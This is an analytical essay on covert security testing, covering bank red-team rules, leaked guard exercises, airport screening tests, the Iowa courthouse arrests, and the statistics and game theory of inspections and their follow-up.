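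Defenders who spot the attack are likely to treat it as real, and the organizers want them to, because they are also testing the bank's ability to detect and respond to attacks. The control team must hear of every detection, so the ECB tells banks to put at least one of its members in a position to receive those reports. The team should let the response run unless it would hurt the business or draw in outsiders who should not be involved. The ECB gives the examples of defenders shutting down critical servers, reporting the incident to a supervisor or going to the police. In such cases, the team's leader pauses the test and deals with the problem while revealing as little as possible.

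If the defenders detect the test, the control team must propose a way to keep the rest of it secret and get the test managers' approval before continuing. As a last resort, the two sides may work together, for example through "catch-and-release", in which the defenders catch the testers and then let them resume. The authority must agree to this beforehand, and the time counts towards the twelve weeks. The summary report must disclose any such cooperation, because a firm that spends the final weeks this way learns less about its ability to notice an intruder. The report must also disclose any "leg-ups", the access or information that the control team gives to testers who are stuck.

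Authorities issue an attestation that a test met the rules. If the defenders find out about the test improperly, the ECB can withhold the attestation, or end the test and require another. The attestation confirms only that the firm ran the test properly, so a bank can receive one even if its defenders noticed nothing for twelve weeks.

Other rules protect the bank from the testers. A team of outside testers needs a manager with at least five years' experience, two more testers with at least two years each, insurance, and references from five earlier jobs. The testers may not bribe, blackmail or threaten employees. Afterwards they must remove their back doors and securely delete the passwords they captured. If they find a security flaw that puts the bank in immediate danger, the control team tells the bank at once, even if that makes the test less secret.

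This is the most complete legal model of a covert test, but it is lenient towards the firm in some respects. The firm proposes the scope, chooses the testers and has months to fix obvious faults before the attack. It also remains fully responsible for any damage, which gives it a reason to prefer a mild attack. The authority limits the firm's influence by approving each stage, and the largest banks may use only outside testers. Even so, the tests measure how defenders cope without warning in a firm whose leaders were told well in advance.

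### Guards who had seen the plans

Keeping the group small does not help if someone in it has a stake in the result. On 26 June 2003, guards at the Y-12 weapons plant in Tennessee fought off four simulated attacks. They expected the exercise but should not have known the plans. A computer simulation had predicted that they would decisively lose two of the four, so the Energy Department's site manager became suspicious and asked for an inquiry.

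The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004) established that two of the guards had watched simulations of all four attacks the day before the test. Both denied that this had affected what they did or what they told others to do. The inspectors then watched the simulations and saw that certain early events would reveal which attack had begun. They called the results tainted and advised against relying on them. They did not show that the guards won because of the leak, since the simulations could have been wrong or the guards could have performed unusually well.

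The inspectors also interviewed more than 30 current and former guards and supervisors. Several described cheating since the mid-1980s at the Energy Department's Oak Ridge sites, which include Y-12. They said managers had told guards which building and wall the attackers would hit and whether there would be a diversion. Guards had followed the attackers on their tour of the site, parked trucks where they would give good cover, and kept six or seven extra armed men on standby. Some had disabled their laser gear by putting the batteries in backwards or smearing mud or Vaseline on the sensors.

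The inspectors found these accounts credible and compelling but had no documents to support them. The two employees accused of passing on secrets denied it. They said training concentrated on the most vulnerable places, which the tests also targeted, so a guard might easily mistake training for a tip-off. That could explain some of the stories about buildings, but not those about batteries. The June 2003 leak is well established, but the twenty-year pattern is probable at best.

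Wackenhut, the contractor that supplied the guards, also helped plan the exercises, and the department considered the company's performance when setting its fee. The inspector general recommended considering whether one company should do both jobs. The manager caught the leak only because he had a prediction to compare with the result. Any overseer can do the same with little effort by writing down beforehand how it expects each part of a test to go, then looking into surprisingly good results as well as bad ones.

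Y-12 had another leak nine years later, when the department sent inspectors to test the guards after the nun and her two companions broke in. The inspection started on 27 August 2012, about a month after the break-in, according to the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012). The Associated Press reported in *DOE Blamed for Compromised Security Test* that the questions for a written test had circulated widely among the guards in advance, and that similar leaks at other sites may have gone undiscovered.

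### A warning to 388 people

A test can also leak through people who never agreed to keep it secret. In late April 2006, testers from the Homeland Security inspector general's office began covertly testing 14 American airports, mainly their controls on access to secure areas. By 28 April they had reached the third, Jacksonville in Florida, where staff had identified two of the testers. Airport and airline security people passed around a warning that reached NetHub, the TSA office that relays messages between headquarters and the airports.

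According to the Department of Homeland Security Office of Inspector General's *Investigation Concerning TSA's Compromise of Covert Testing Methods* (2009), NetHub then retitled the warning "Notice of Possible Security Test" and sent it to about 388 TSA staff. The message described how the testers changed the date on a boarding pass to get through the checkpoint, and mentioned a white woman whose identity document showed an Asian woman's picture. The head of TSA's security operations had it recalled within 14 minutes, but at least 187 people read it. Four officials at three airports that had not yet been tested had received it.

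Several senior TSA officials knew about the message, including the one who dealt with the testing team. Nobody told the inspector general, so the testers continued to the other 11 airports without a chance to change their methods or their people.

TSA denied that it had compromised the tests. It said that local police had spread the word first and that the duty officer had feared impostors were posing as federal employees. In Government Executive's *TSA chief denies screeners tipped to security testing* (2007), the agency's head, Kip Hawley, calls the email a mistake but not cheating. The inspector general replied that if TSA had feared impostors, it would surely have alerted the FBI and its own intelligence staff, but it alerted neither. This reply strongly undercuts the duty officer's account. TSA was right that word of the tests had already spread, but that gave it more reason to tell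 the testers, and its silence after the recall is the hardest part to excuse.

The airport staff who started the chain have a better defence. If the couple with the stack of false documents had been terrorists, quickly warning other airports would have been the right response. An overseer can't ask staff to pass on warnings about real attackers but keep quiet about testers when the two look the same. It can give staff a number to call before they broadcast a warning, and plan to change its methods after a discovery. Most importantly, it can expect that staff will discover the testing during a long series, and can treat the later results with more caution than the first.

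Some tip-offs were deliberate, or appeared to be. The same inspector general confirmed a whistleblower's claim that a private company's screeners in San Francisco had received warnings of undercover tests, according to News On 6's *Report supports charge that airport screeners were alerted to covert testers*. AviationPros' *Investigation looks at airport-screener testing* (2007) says screeners in Jackson, Mississippi, also had advance notice, and dates the tests at the two airports to 2003 and 2004.

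After the email, the inspector general's office reviewed whom it should tell and decided to keep informing airport police and TSA's director at each airport in advance, as a courtesy from an outside agency and to avoid disrupting operations. TSA's own testers give notice only immediately before a test. Neither group wants the managers and supervisors below the director to know beforehand. The shorter notice seems almost as safe, since the police need to know only by the time somebody might draw a gun.

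### Whose courthouse was it?

In September 2019 the Iowa Judicial Branch had the security company Coalfire test its buildings and computers. Two Coalfire testers, Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn, got into the judicial building in Des Moines and left a business card there. According to the testers' court filing, *Statement of Facts* (2026), a court employee congratulated them on the morning of 10 September. That night they went to the Dallas County courthouse and found a door unlocked. They closed and locked it so that they could test it properly, then began trying to get in.

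Police officers arrived and caught the testers. By the testers' account, given in *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard* (Diaz, 2026), six law enforcement officials checked their story and told them they were free to go. Chad Leonard, the county sheriff, then had them arrested. They spent more than 12 hours in jail and faced burglary charges, which prosecutors later dropped. Local authorities objected that the state's court administration had no power to let anyone into the building (Security Today, 2020).

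The testers had a letter, but the agreement behind it was flawed. *De Mercurio and Wynn's Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County* (2026) maintains that the testers' client had authorized physical tests at five locations. The court system said it had hired Coalfire to look for weaknesses in computer security, not to break into courthouses. The Iowa Supreme Court hired a law firm to investigate. The Iowa Judicial Branch's announcement, *Iowa Supreme Court Hires Law Firm for Independent Investigation*, describes the entries as events that "appear to have happened during security testing exercises", a vague description from the organization that ordered the exercises. The law firm concluded that the contract was ambiguous about physical tests after business hours and that the courts had managed it poorly (Associated Press, 2019).

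Dallas County and Leonard agreed in January 2026 to pay the two men $600,000, ending a six-year dispute over whether their work was authorized. The testers take the settlement as proof that it was, but no court decided whether a state office could permit a night-time entry to a county building.

Making the sheriff a trusted agent might have prevented all this. He could have kept the test secret from his deputies and still found out whether they answered the alarm. Any objection from him would also have come before anyone picked a lock. European banks face the same problem when a supplier runs some of their systems, and their rules allow a few of the supplier's people to join the control team. Iowa's chief justice later issued new guidelines for security tests, as KGLO's *New rules for cybersecurity tests after controversial courthouse break-ins* reports.

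### People who never agreed to take part

DeMercurio and Wynn knew they were part of a test, but the Hawthorn Center, a state psychiatric hospital for children near Detroit, held an armed-intruder drill on 21 December 2022 without telling its patients or most of its staff. Someone at the front desk announced over the loudspeakers that two armed men were inside and that shots had been fired, according to the families' and employees' lawyer, quoted by the Associated Press (2024). People hid under desks, barricaded doors, sent messages to their families and called the emergency services.

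Four police agencies responded to an unannounced active shooter drill in Michigan, and none knew about the drill, according to ClickOnDetroit's *State pays $13M settlement for unannounced active shooter drill* (2024). Two employees played the intruders, and Michigan News Source reports that armed officers surrounded them. The state agreed to pay $13 million to 50 patients and 90 employees, according to Campus Safety's *Michigan to Pay $13 Million Settlement* (2024).

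The organizers did not tell the police or the dispatchers about the drill, though they were the people who most needed to know. A telephone call to them would have removed the danger of a shooting without reducing the surprise inside the building. It would not have spared the children, who were patients in a psychiatric hospital and had no role in operating its security controls. Frightening them revealed nothing that a test of the staff alone could not have revealed. It is better to make a test less realistic than to terrify bystanders.

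In January 2010, Slovak police tested security at Poprad airport by hiding about 90 grams of real plastic explosive in the luggage of a passenger who knew nothing about it. They failed to retrieve the explosive, and the man flew home to Dublin with it. Irish police learned of this three days later, raided his flat and held him for several hours before accepting that he was innocent.

The police could have avoided this. The American testers described earlier use simulated bombs and carry their own bags, so an item that screeners miss stays with someone who knows what it is. The Slovak police may have used real explosive because a sniffer dog needs a real scent, but an officer could have carried the bag. The plan also had no reliable way to keep a missed sample from being flown out. Someone with the power to hold the aircraft should have counted the samples back in before it left.

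### Does surprise itself change behaviour?

These precautions assume that people behave differently when they know someone is checking. Some of the best evidence comes from hospitals. The Joint Commission, a private body that accredits most American hospitals, sends inspectors openly but without notice for visits that usually last most of a week.

*Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) compared 244,787 admissions in inspection weeks with about 1.46 million in the three weeks before and after. The data covered 1,984 hospitals from 2008 to 2012 and patients insured by Medicare, the federal programme mainly for people over 65.

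| Patients who died within 30 days of admission | Other weeks | Inspection weeks | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All hospitals | 7.21% | 7.03% | −0.12 points (−0.22 to −0.01) |
| Major teaching hospitals | 6.41% | 5.93% | −0.38 points (−0.74 to −0.03) |

For all hospitals, the adjusted difference is roughly 290 fewer deaths among patients admitted in inspection weeks. The interval is wide, from about 25 to 540, and nearly includes zero. To test whether the drop was due to chance, the researchers randomly shuffled the inspection dates 1,000 times, and the real drop was larger than 99.5 percent of the shuffled results. The result for teaching hospitals is less certain because it comes from a smaller group, and its interval also nearly reaches zero.

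The number of admissions, the patients' characteristics and the procedures they had were all similar in inspection and comparison weeks, so there is little sign that hospitals had healthier patients during inspections, as they might have if doctors had put off risky operations. Season can't explain much either, since the comparison weeks fall just before and after each visit. Staff might have recorded illnesses more thoroughly with inspectors around, which would distort the adjustment for how sick patients were. It would not affect the unadjusted death rate, which also fell.

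The remaining explanation is that staff took more care, or that senior people spent more time on the wards. But the study found no significant change in its other measures of safety, such as complications that good care should prevent, which weakens this explanation, and nobody knows what the staff did differently. Deaths also depend mostly on how ill patients are, so even a large change in staff behaviour would change the number of deaths only slightly. Guards have far more control over whether they check a badge, so being watched could have a much bigger effect on badge checks.

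The hospital staff had no warning, but they still seem to have changed what they did once the inspectors arrived. Surprise only kept them from starting earlier, and it did so only partly, because hospitals know that a visit is due between about 18 months and three years after the last one. Some probably prepare as the date gets closer. If they do, the neighbouring weeks were already better than usual, and the study understates the difference between inspection weeks and ordinary ones. Defenders at a European bank can also anticipate a test, because they know the three-year cycle.

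## How much a pass or a failure proves

If guards don't recognize a covert test and the tester gets in, the overseer learns that a way in exists. If they stop the tester, the overseer learns only that one attempt, by one person on one day, failed. Herley (2016) generalizes this to computer security in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, arguing that observation can show that something is insecure but never that it is secure. Herley had used a password of six lowercase characters at a large online shop for fifteen years without trouble. This doesn't prove the password safe, because a thief could still guess it.

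A successful attack is also limited evidence, because it may come from a fault in the test, such as laser gear that fails to register a hit. A single success shows little about how often attackers would get in. The true rate could plausibly be as low as 5 percent, since an attacker would then still succeed on the first try one time in twenty. A 5 percent rate is reason enough to act when the target is material that could go into a dirty bomb, but an overseer checking for pocketknives in federal buildings would want a better estimate before spending money.

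Passes are more useful when the overseer tests a narrower claim. A few dozen attempts can test whether attackers of a certain kind get in less than 5 percent of the time. Nobody can confirm that a site will never be broken into, because that claim has no end date.

### From a run of passes to a bound

Let p be the attacker's chance of success on each attempt. Assume that p is the same every time and that no attempt affects another. The chance that all n attempts fail is then (1 − p)^n. A clean run is unlikely if p is large, so the overseer looks for the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5 percent of the time:

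(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Any higher p would make the clean run even less likely, so the overseer can say with 95 percent confidence that p is no higher than this value. Rearranging the equation gives the number of attempts needed to reach a chosen bound p as ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p), rounded up.

| Attempts, all stopped | Upper bound on the attacker's success rate | Chance that this many attempts would expose a control that fails one time in five |
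|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 20% |
| 2 | 78% | 36% |
| 5 | 45% | 67% |
| 20 | 14% | 99% |
| 59 | just under 5% | almost 100% |
| 299 | just under 1% | almost 100% |

Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derived the same bound for small medical trials in which no patient suffers the feared side effect. In one example, a cancer drug can leave up to 31 percent of patients with permanent hearing loss. If seven patients take the drug with a protective treatment and none loses hearing, a doctor can be 90 percent confident that the rate with the treatment is below 31 percent. The rate could still be 28 percent, and they warn against inferring from a few clean results that a treatment is harmless.

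A nuclear plant's wins in both exercises of an inspection are weaker evidence than the results from those seven patients. Based on those two wins alone, the rate at which mock attackers would beat the plant could be as high as 78 percent. Few people would believe that of an American plant, and reasonably so, because other plants rarely lose. But the other plants' records are reassuring only if this plant resembles them.

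Suppose a plant would lose one exercise in five. It would lose at least one exercise in 36 percent of inspections that included two, and in 20 percent of inspections that included only one, as the NRC's have since January 2026. With an inspection every three years, the plant would go about eight years on average before its first loss if each inspection included two exercises, and fifteen if each included one.

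### Two failures in 33, and 67 in 70

When some attempts succeed, similar reasoning gives a range for the true success rate. The range leaves out any rate that would produce a result at least as high as the one observed, or at least as low, less than 2.5 percent of the time. The two losses in the 33 nuclear exercises of 2025 give a rate of 6 percent, with a range from 0.7 to 20 percent.

Combining results from more years narrows the range. According to the NRC, plants lost one of 35 exercises in 2023, and one more was indeterminate. Over the two years, plants lost three of 68 exercises, or 4.4 percent, with a range from 0.9 to 12 percent. Combining the results this way assumes that the exercises were equally hard in both years.

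Counting sites gives a much less precise estimate, since two failed sites out of 18 would be consistent with a failure rate anywhere from 1 to 35 percent. One year of results is therefore barely enough to rule out the 36 percent failure rate that GAO's figures imply for the 1990s. Lyman's estimate that five to ten percent of plants still fail each year is better evidence because it draws on more than one year.

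Screeners missed 67 of 70 items in the 2015 airport tests, a miss rate of 96 percent with a range from 88 to 99 percent. A modest number of tests is enough here because even the low end of that range is very poor. Good performance is much harder to demonstrate. To show that they missed fewer than 5 percent of items like these, screeners would have had to catch 59 in a row, or 92 out of 93.

These ranges account only for chance, so they don't make different tests comparable. Power Magazine's *Nuclear Power Plant Security Forces Fare Better on Inspections than TSA Agents* compared one loss in 23 nuclear exercises in 2014 with the airport screeners' 95 percent failure rate. It noted that the methods differed but still called the nuclear result reassuring. The guards knew an attack was coming and the screeners did not, so we can't tell from the gap which group is better at its job.

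### Where the assumptions break

The formula treats attempts as random draws from everything an attacker might do, but testers choose their attempts. John Pistole, a former head of TSA, told a House hearing that testers know the agency's procedures exactly and can hide things better than the best terrorists could, according to ABC News. If so, the 95 percent figure exaggerates the danger. This is a fair point about some tests, but it can't explain all of the misses. Fortune (2015) reported that in one test, the tester set off a metal detector and the officers still failed to identify the fake explosive.

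Choosing hard scenarios also makes a pass stronger evidence than the formula implies. NRC inspectors aim their attacks at a plant's weak points, so two wins against those attacks may be better evidence than twenty against attacks chosen at random. How much better depends on the inspectors' skill at finding weak points, which no formula can provide.

The inspectors also don't look beyond the design-basis threat. Herley's argument applies closely here. A site can demonstrate that it meets a list of security goals, but an attacker who succeeds with something that isn't on the list disproves the claim that the list is sufficient. No observation could refute the claim that every item on it is necessary. A new attack can therefore justify adding an item, but a decade without attacks can't justify removing one. No exercise could settle which weapons belong in the design-basis threat, which may be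 one reason the industry and the NRC have argued about it for so long.

Attempts also tend to succeed or fail together. If a tester makes five attempts on each of four visits, always against the same tired shift, the twenty attempts may amount to only four. If none gets through, the upper bound on the success rate is then 53 percent instead of 14. According to WTVR's *TSA screeners failed tests to detect explosives, weapons* (2015), the 70 airport tests took place at dozens of airports. That spread makes the national figure more trustworthy but leaves at most about three tests per airport on average, too few to tell a good airport from a bad one.

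Defenders change as well. The NRC completed its seventh three-year cycle of exercises in 2025. A plant that had won two exercises in every cycle would have fourteen straight wins, which would put an upper bound of 19 percent on its chance of losing if the plant had stayed the same. But many of the guards who won the early exercises will have left, and the plant's barriers and strategy will have changed. Old wins should therefore count for less than new ones, and so should old losses if the plant has fixed what caused them.

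An average failure rate can hide a bad site. A fleet in which every plant loses 6 percent of its exercises has about the same overall rate as one in which nine plants in ten lose 1 percent and the tenth loses half. Both cases fit the 2025 results, and only repeated tests of the same plants could distinguish them. The NRC's public report gives totals but puts the details in an unpublished enclosure, so outsiders can't compare individual plants.

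The same arithmetic is more worrying for ten routes into a single building, because an attacker can choose among them. If nine routes let an intruder through 1 percent of the time and the tenth does so half the time, testers who pick routes at random will get in on about 6 percent of attempts. If they make twenty attempts, there is about a 30 percent chance that all of them will fail. The overseer would then report an upper bound of 14 percent for a building that a well-informed attacker could enter half the time.

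### Measuring a rate or hunting for the worst flaw

An overseer who wants to estimate how often a control fails should draw sites, shifts and types of attempt at random from a list prepared in advance. The overseer should also fix the number of attempts before testing starts, and the testers should continue after an attempt succeeds, because stopping there makes the control look worse than it is.

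TSA's Office of Inspection follows much of this advice. According to GAO, its technical staff calculate how many airports a study needs and then choose them at random, and their reports must give a confidence interval for each detection rate. But the office does not choose its attacks at random, and its officials said they generally avoid testing weaknesses they already understand. Each rate therefore describes one kind of attack, and averaging the rates would not give the chance that a real terrorist gets through.

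Searching for the worst flaw requires almost the opposite method. The overseer gives skilled testers inside information and plenty of time, and lets them abandon whatever isn't working. If they succeed, they report the route they found and the effort it took. The share of attempts that succeeded means little, because the testers were learning as they went. If they find nothing, the overseer can report only its judgement that skilled people searched hard for a certain number of weeks.

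When a single loss would be a catastrophe, as at a nuclear plant, searching for weaknesses matters more than measuring the average failure rate, because one unprotected route could allow that loss even if the average is low. Airport checkpoints also need a failure rate, so that TSA can see whether training helps. The two methods work best in sequence, with a search to find attacks nobody had thought of and then random sampling to measure how often each one works across the country.

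### When the chance of a test changes behaviour

Tests may also affect what an organization does on days when no tester comes. Game theorists have studied this since the 1960s, beginning with arms control. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys the field. In an inspection game, an inspector with limited resources faces an organization that could gain by breaking the rules, and each plans with the other in mind.

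In the simplest version, an organization complies when

q × F > s

where q is the chance that a test catches the violation, F is the penalty and s is what the organization saves by not complying. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, works through the case of ticket inspectors on public transport. A passenger pays when the chance of a check times the fine exceeds the fare, so with a fare of 2 and a fine of 40, inspectors need to check slightly more than one trip in twenty.

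A hypothetical plant could save $20,000 a week by leaving some guard posts empty. It faces one inspection in a three-year cycle of 156 weeks, and failing it costs $10 million. If the inspection is equally likely to fall in any week and is certain to expose the empty posts, the expected penalty is $10 million ÷ 156, or about $64,000 a week, so the plant fills the posts. If the inspection is instead a single mock attack, which a plant with empty posts loses one time in five, the expected penalty falls to about $13,000 a week, and the plant saves money by leaving the posts empty. With two such exercises, where losing either one means failing, the chance of failure is 36 percent and the expected penalty is about $23,000 a week, which is just enough to make filling the posts worthwhile.

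All of this depends on the plant not knowing which week the exercise will be. If it knows, it can fill the posts that week and leave some empty in the other 155 to save money, and no penalty will change that. A scheduled exercise can still improve the guards' skill and the defence plan, but it can't deter a plant from skimping on security between exercises.

One problem with random timing is that after an inspection in week 10, the plant knows it won't be inspected again for 146 weeks. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) analyses this situation, with the repeated theft of nuclear material as one example. The inspector has to spread a limited number of inspections over a longer period, and the organization can count them. When one inspection is left and n periods remain, the inspector should use it now with probability 1/(n + b), where b is the penalty for a violation divided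 by the gain from it. With three periods and a penalty equal to the gain, the inspector should inspect in the first period with probability 1/4. If the inspection is still unused in the second period, the inspector should use it then with probability 1/3, and if it is still unused after that, in the last period. In this example, half of all inspections fall in the last period, because an early inspection leaves the organization free to commit violations in the remaining periods.

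The inspector does better still by publicly committing to such a random schedule. The organization then obeys the rules as long as any inspection remains. So an overseer can gain by announcing how likely a test is while keeping the date secret. The overseer could also decide at random each week whether to test, so that the organization can never rule one out. In the invented example, a 1 in 156 chance each week would leave 37 percent of three-year cycles without a test, which the law on nuclear exercises would not allow. The overseer could instead keep the scheduled exercise and add small unannounced checks, such as counting the guards at their posts.

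Real inspections fall short of the model for several reasons. Munich's transport network checked tickets about as often as Avenhaus's formula recommends, and the fines should have covered the cost of the inspectors, but they brought in only about half of it. Avenhaus attributes this partly to regular fare dodgers recognizing the inspectors before they could start checking. TSA has tried to make its tests harder to anticipate by telling local coordinators to vary the hour and the day.

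The penalty for failing may also be too small. Nuclear plants that lost mock attacks in recent years only had to correct the weakness, and if the penalty is close to zero, even weekly tests would not make compliance worthwhile.

Honest organizations sometimes fail too. If the invented plant would lose one exercise in twenty even with every post filled, it would fail about 10 percent of two-exercise inspections. Leaving posts empty then adds only 26 percentage points to its risk of failing, or about $17,000 a week in expected penalties, so the plant again has reason to leave them empty. The industry's complaints about unfair exercises therefore have some merit, since a test that good plants also fail deters less. But this is a reason to make the tests more accurate, not to remove the penalty.

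The model also assumes that failures are choices. A company may decide to leave a post empty, but a screener who misses a gun on an X-ray image didn't decide to. Even when a failure is a choice, the manager who saved money that way may have left the company before it pays the penalty.

Studies of tax audits raise a further doubt, about whether a test changes later behaviour. Beer, Erard and colleagues (2025) review models of how an audit affects what a taxpayer does afterwards and find no clear prediction. Depending on the assumptions, an audit may deter cheating or encourage it. Someone just audited might reasonably think another audit is unlikely for a while. They also cite a survey of people known to have been audited. Most of those audited face to face acknowledged it, while most of those audited by letter said they had never been audited. A covert test could easily have the same weakness,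 because staff who never learn that a tester got past them have no reason to expect another test.

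## What happens after a test is failed

For a failed test to improve security, somebody has to record what went wrong, assign the problem to an owner, set a deadline, change the control, test it again and close the case only if the change worked. American airport security has had trouble at each of these stages. Outsiders know this mainly because auditors publish reports on the follow-up even when they keep the test results secret.

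### Nine weaknesses without an owner

Fixing a weakness at a checkpoint may require new equipment, procedures and training, which different TSA offices handle. In 2015 TSA set up a Security Vulnerability Management Process to get those offices to work together. The Office of Inspection, which runs covert tests from TSA headquarters, submitted nine weaknesses it had found. GAO found that the process had resolved none of them by September 2018. In some cases TSA had taken up to seven months to decide which office should lead the repair.

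Charles Johnson, a GAO director, updated these findings at the June 2019 House hearing where Bumgardner testified for the inspector general. The process had still resolved none of the nine, although TSA had closed one by other means. Some had been in the system for more than a year, and some for more than three.

The process had no deadlines. GAO recommended adding them, along with a way to enforce them, and TSA rewrote the process's charter. The committee in charge must now name an owner and have a repair plan within 60 days of receiving a weakness. Each weakness also gets an executive sponsor at TSA. TSA reviews progress every quarter and refers missed deadlines to a group that includes the agency's head.

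GAO has since closed all nine recommendations in its 2019 report as implemented. There were also nine weaknesses, but the matching number is a coincidence. For the recommendations on deadlines, GAO's evidence was the new charter, which shows how the process was designed but not whether TSA's offices then met the 60 days. GAO's record of the recommendations also does not include outcomes for the weaknesses that prompted them. TSA may have fixed every one, but "closed as implemented" does not mean that it did.

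The inspector general also had a backlog of recommendations to TSA. Of the 136 the office had made since 2014, 39 were still open, including 17 from fiscal year 2017 or earlier. The older ones concerned matters such as testing screening equipment, which partly excuses the delay, since a government can't design and buy a new scanner in 90 days. Another reason, Bumgardner said, was that when the office asked for a change that produced results, TSA often sent too little evidence to show that it had made one.

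David Pekoske, then head of TSA, promised the hearing more covert tests, including repeats after each change to see whether it had worked. Retests are easy to skip because by then everyone involved wants the problem to be over, but only a retest can show that a repair failed. After the inspector general's testers beat the body scanners in 2015, TSA worked through a long list of corrections. More than two years later, new covert tests still found weaknesses in both the equipment and the officers' work, according to Defense Daily's *DHS IG Finds Vulnerabilities In TSA Checkpoint Screening*.

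The committee's chairman, Elijah Cummings, asked Pekoske what would happen to all this if he left. Pekoske replied that he had a five-year term and meant to serve it. He served it and began a second, but the incoming administration removed him in January 2025. TSA had only an acting head when an urgent finding arrived that summer.

### The shoes-on finding

American passengers had to take off their shoes because Richard Reid tried to detonate explosives hidden in his shoes on a flight to Miami in December 2001. Kristi Noem, then Secretary of Homeland Security, ended the requirement on 8 July 2025. According to WTOP, her department expected shorter waits and said its "cutting-edge technological advancements and multi-layered security approach" would maintain security.

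Seven weeks later, on 26 August, the department's inspector general, Joseph Cuffari, sent Noem a "Seven-Day Letter", a rare warning for especially serious problems that the secretary must by law pass to Congress within seven days. Covert testers had found a problem at the checkpoints that needed swift correction. The finding is classified, but press accounts agree that it concerned full-body scanners that can't scan shoes. Accounts differ on how many. Senator Tammy Duckworth's later letter to TSA refers to "certain" scanners, while The Daily Beast's *ICE Barbie Hid Report That Exposed Her Own Dangerous Blunder*, retelling a Wall Street Journal story, refers to "most" of them.

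On 18 September Noem's department restricted the finding to 13 people. CBS News' *A security warning, buried*, which draws on the inspector general's correspondence, lists three members of Congress, two of the inspector general's staff, seven employees of the department and one person in the Executive Office of the President. Anyone else needed Noem's written permission. Some secrecy made sense, since an attacker would learn from the finding where to hide a bomb. But none of the 13 was a leader of TSA, the agency that would have to fix the problem. Cuffari asked Noem to lift the restriction so his office could discuss the finding with TSA, but got no answer.

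Cuffari issued the final report on 1 November. The department then had 90 days, until 30 January 2026, to say whether it agreed and what it would do. It sent nothing, despite his letters in December, February and March. Noem told Congress under oath that the department had already carried out "all of the recommendations". In a memo of 4 March, Cuffari wrote that his office had received no evidence of this, written or oral.

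According to *Duckworth Demands DHS Rescind Noem's Reckless 'Shoes On' Airport Screening Policy*, from the office of Senator Tammy Duckworth, TSA's acting head, Ha Nguyen McNeill, testified that she had read the final report in November 2025 and agreed with it. If so, TSA could at least have put its agreement in writing, which is most of what the first deadline required. But her staff may still have lacked access to the restricted finding, and they could hardly have designed a fix without it.

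Cuffari also complained to Congress, in a letter of 2 March that Senator Gary Peters released, that the department had "systematically obstructed" his work. He listed 11 cases in which officials refused or withdrew access to records, none of them about shoes. Noem denied blocking him. By law, Cuffari explained, a secretary may limit an inspector general's access or stop an audit to protect national security, but must give the reasons in writing, and the inspector general must then tell the President and Congress. He wrote that no secretary had ever sent him such a notice. Restricting who may read a finding slows an audit much as limiting access does, but the restriction in the shoes case apparently led to no such notice.

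Spokespeople for the department and TSA called the report misleading and said the agencies had taken all the recommended steps, according to IBTimes UK's *Watchdog Claims Kristi Noem Ended Shoes-Off Rule Despite TSA Warning*. They said the decision rested on careful risk assessments, some from earlier administrations, and cited more than 1,000 red-team tests. The White House also backed Noem.

The reply, as reported, gives neither the hiding places nor the results of the thousand tests. If testers had hidden something in a shoe every time and screeners had always found it, the formula for a clean run would put the attacker's success rate below 0.3 percent. But a thousand attempts with a gun in a bag would not measure how well screeners check shoes. TSA may well have changed its procedures quietly without documenting the change. If so, it could easily have settled the matter by showing proof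 to the two people on the list of 13 who worked for the inspector general.

Duckworth, the senior Democrat on the Senate's aviation subcommittee, demanded on 3 April that TSA bring back the old rule until it had fixed the problem and the inspector general had tested the fix. CBS News' *Senate Democrat demands that TSA lift its "shoes-on" policy* describes this as the first direct call from a lawmaker to reverse the policy. Her letter is partisan in tone, but the order of steps she proposed is sound. NRC inspectors do something similar when they stay at a nuclear plant until temporary measures are in place. Buying scanners takes years, whereas TSA could have restored the old rule almost overnight, though queues would have been longer.

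TSA kept the policy. Noem lost her post in March, and her successor, Markwayne Mullin, defended the policy at a House hearing in November (Price, 2026, *Mullin defends TSA shoes-on policy after congressman calls classified briefing 'very concerning'*). He told Representative Eli Crane, a Republican, that the change had never put anyone at risk. The public cannot verify that claim or the congressman's alarm.

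### The FAA's red team before September 2001

Federal officials had faced a similar accusation a generation earlier. The FAA set up a red team after the bombing of Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988. Bogdan Dzakovic, one of the team's leaders, told the 9/11 Commission in 2003 that the team had breached security up to 90 percent of the time. He said FAA managers told the team not to write up its reports or retest the worst airports, and that the agency later began warning airports that the testers were coming.

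Dzakovic took his complaint to the Office of Special Counsel, which handles disclosures by federal whistleblowers, and the Transportation Department's inspector general investigated. The results, announced in 2003, confirmed that the FAA had grossly mismanaged the red team and so created a substantial danger to the public. The investigation did not establish that managers had deliberately suppressed the team's findings, but security weaknesses stay open whether officials neglect them or hide them.

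The FAA could follow up when it wanted to, as it did with the airport doors in 1999 and 2000. But in that case an outside auditor had found the problem first and was checking the FAA's progress. The red team reported only to the FAA's own managers, who could disregard its results without anyone outside the agency noticing. This difference in oversight is probably not the whole explanation, but it also fits the shoes-on case, where most of what the public knows comes from an inspector general's repeated letters.

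People still argue about whether acting on the red team's warnings would have prevented the attacks. In September 2026, CBS News' *Is the TSA making airport security more convenient* featured a former FAA special agent who says the attacks should never have happened, because the government knew about the vulnerabilities. The government did know that its checkpoints were poor, but the FAA's rules in 2001 allowed passengers to carry knives with blades shorter than four inches, so even a perfect screener could have let one through. The hijackers also relied on crews who had learned to cooperate with hijackers rather than resist them. Better screening might have disrupted the plot or forced a change of weapons, but nobody can say how likely that was. Dzakovic's complaint about the FAA's management doesn't depend on the answer.

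### What secrecy protects and what it costs

An attacker could use results that show which object gets through, where it was hidden and which machine missed it as instructions. The shoes-on finding is one such result. A single national detection rate is much less useful to an attacker because it doesn't explain how to get through, though a low rate might encourage someone who was hesitating and a high rate might deter them.

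If an agency published only its good rates, people would soon learn to assume that any unpublished rate was bad. To hide its bad rates, it would also have to withhold the good ones that would reassure the public. This is a respectable argument for keeping all the rates secret.

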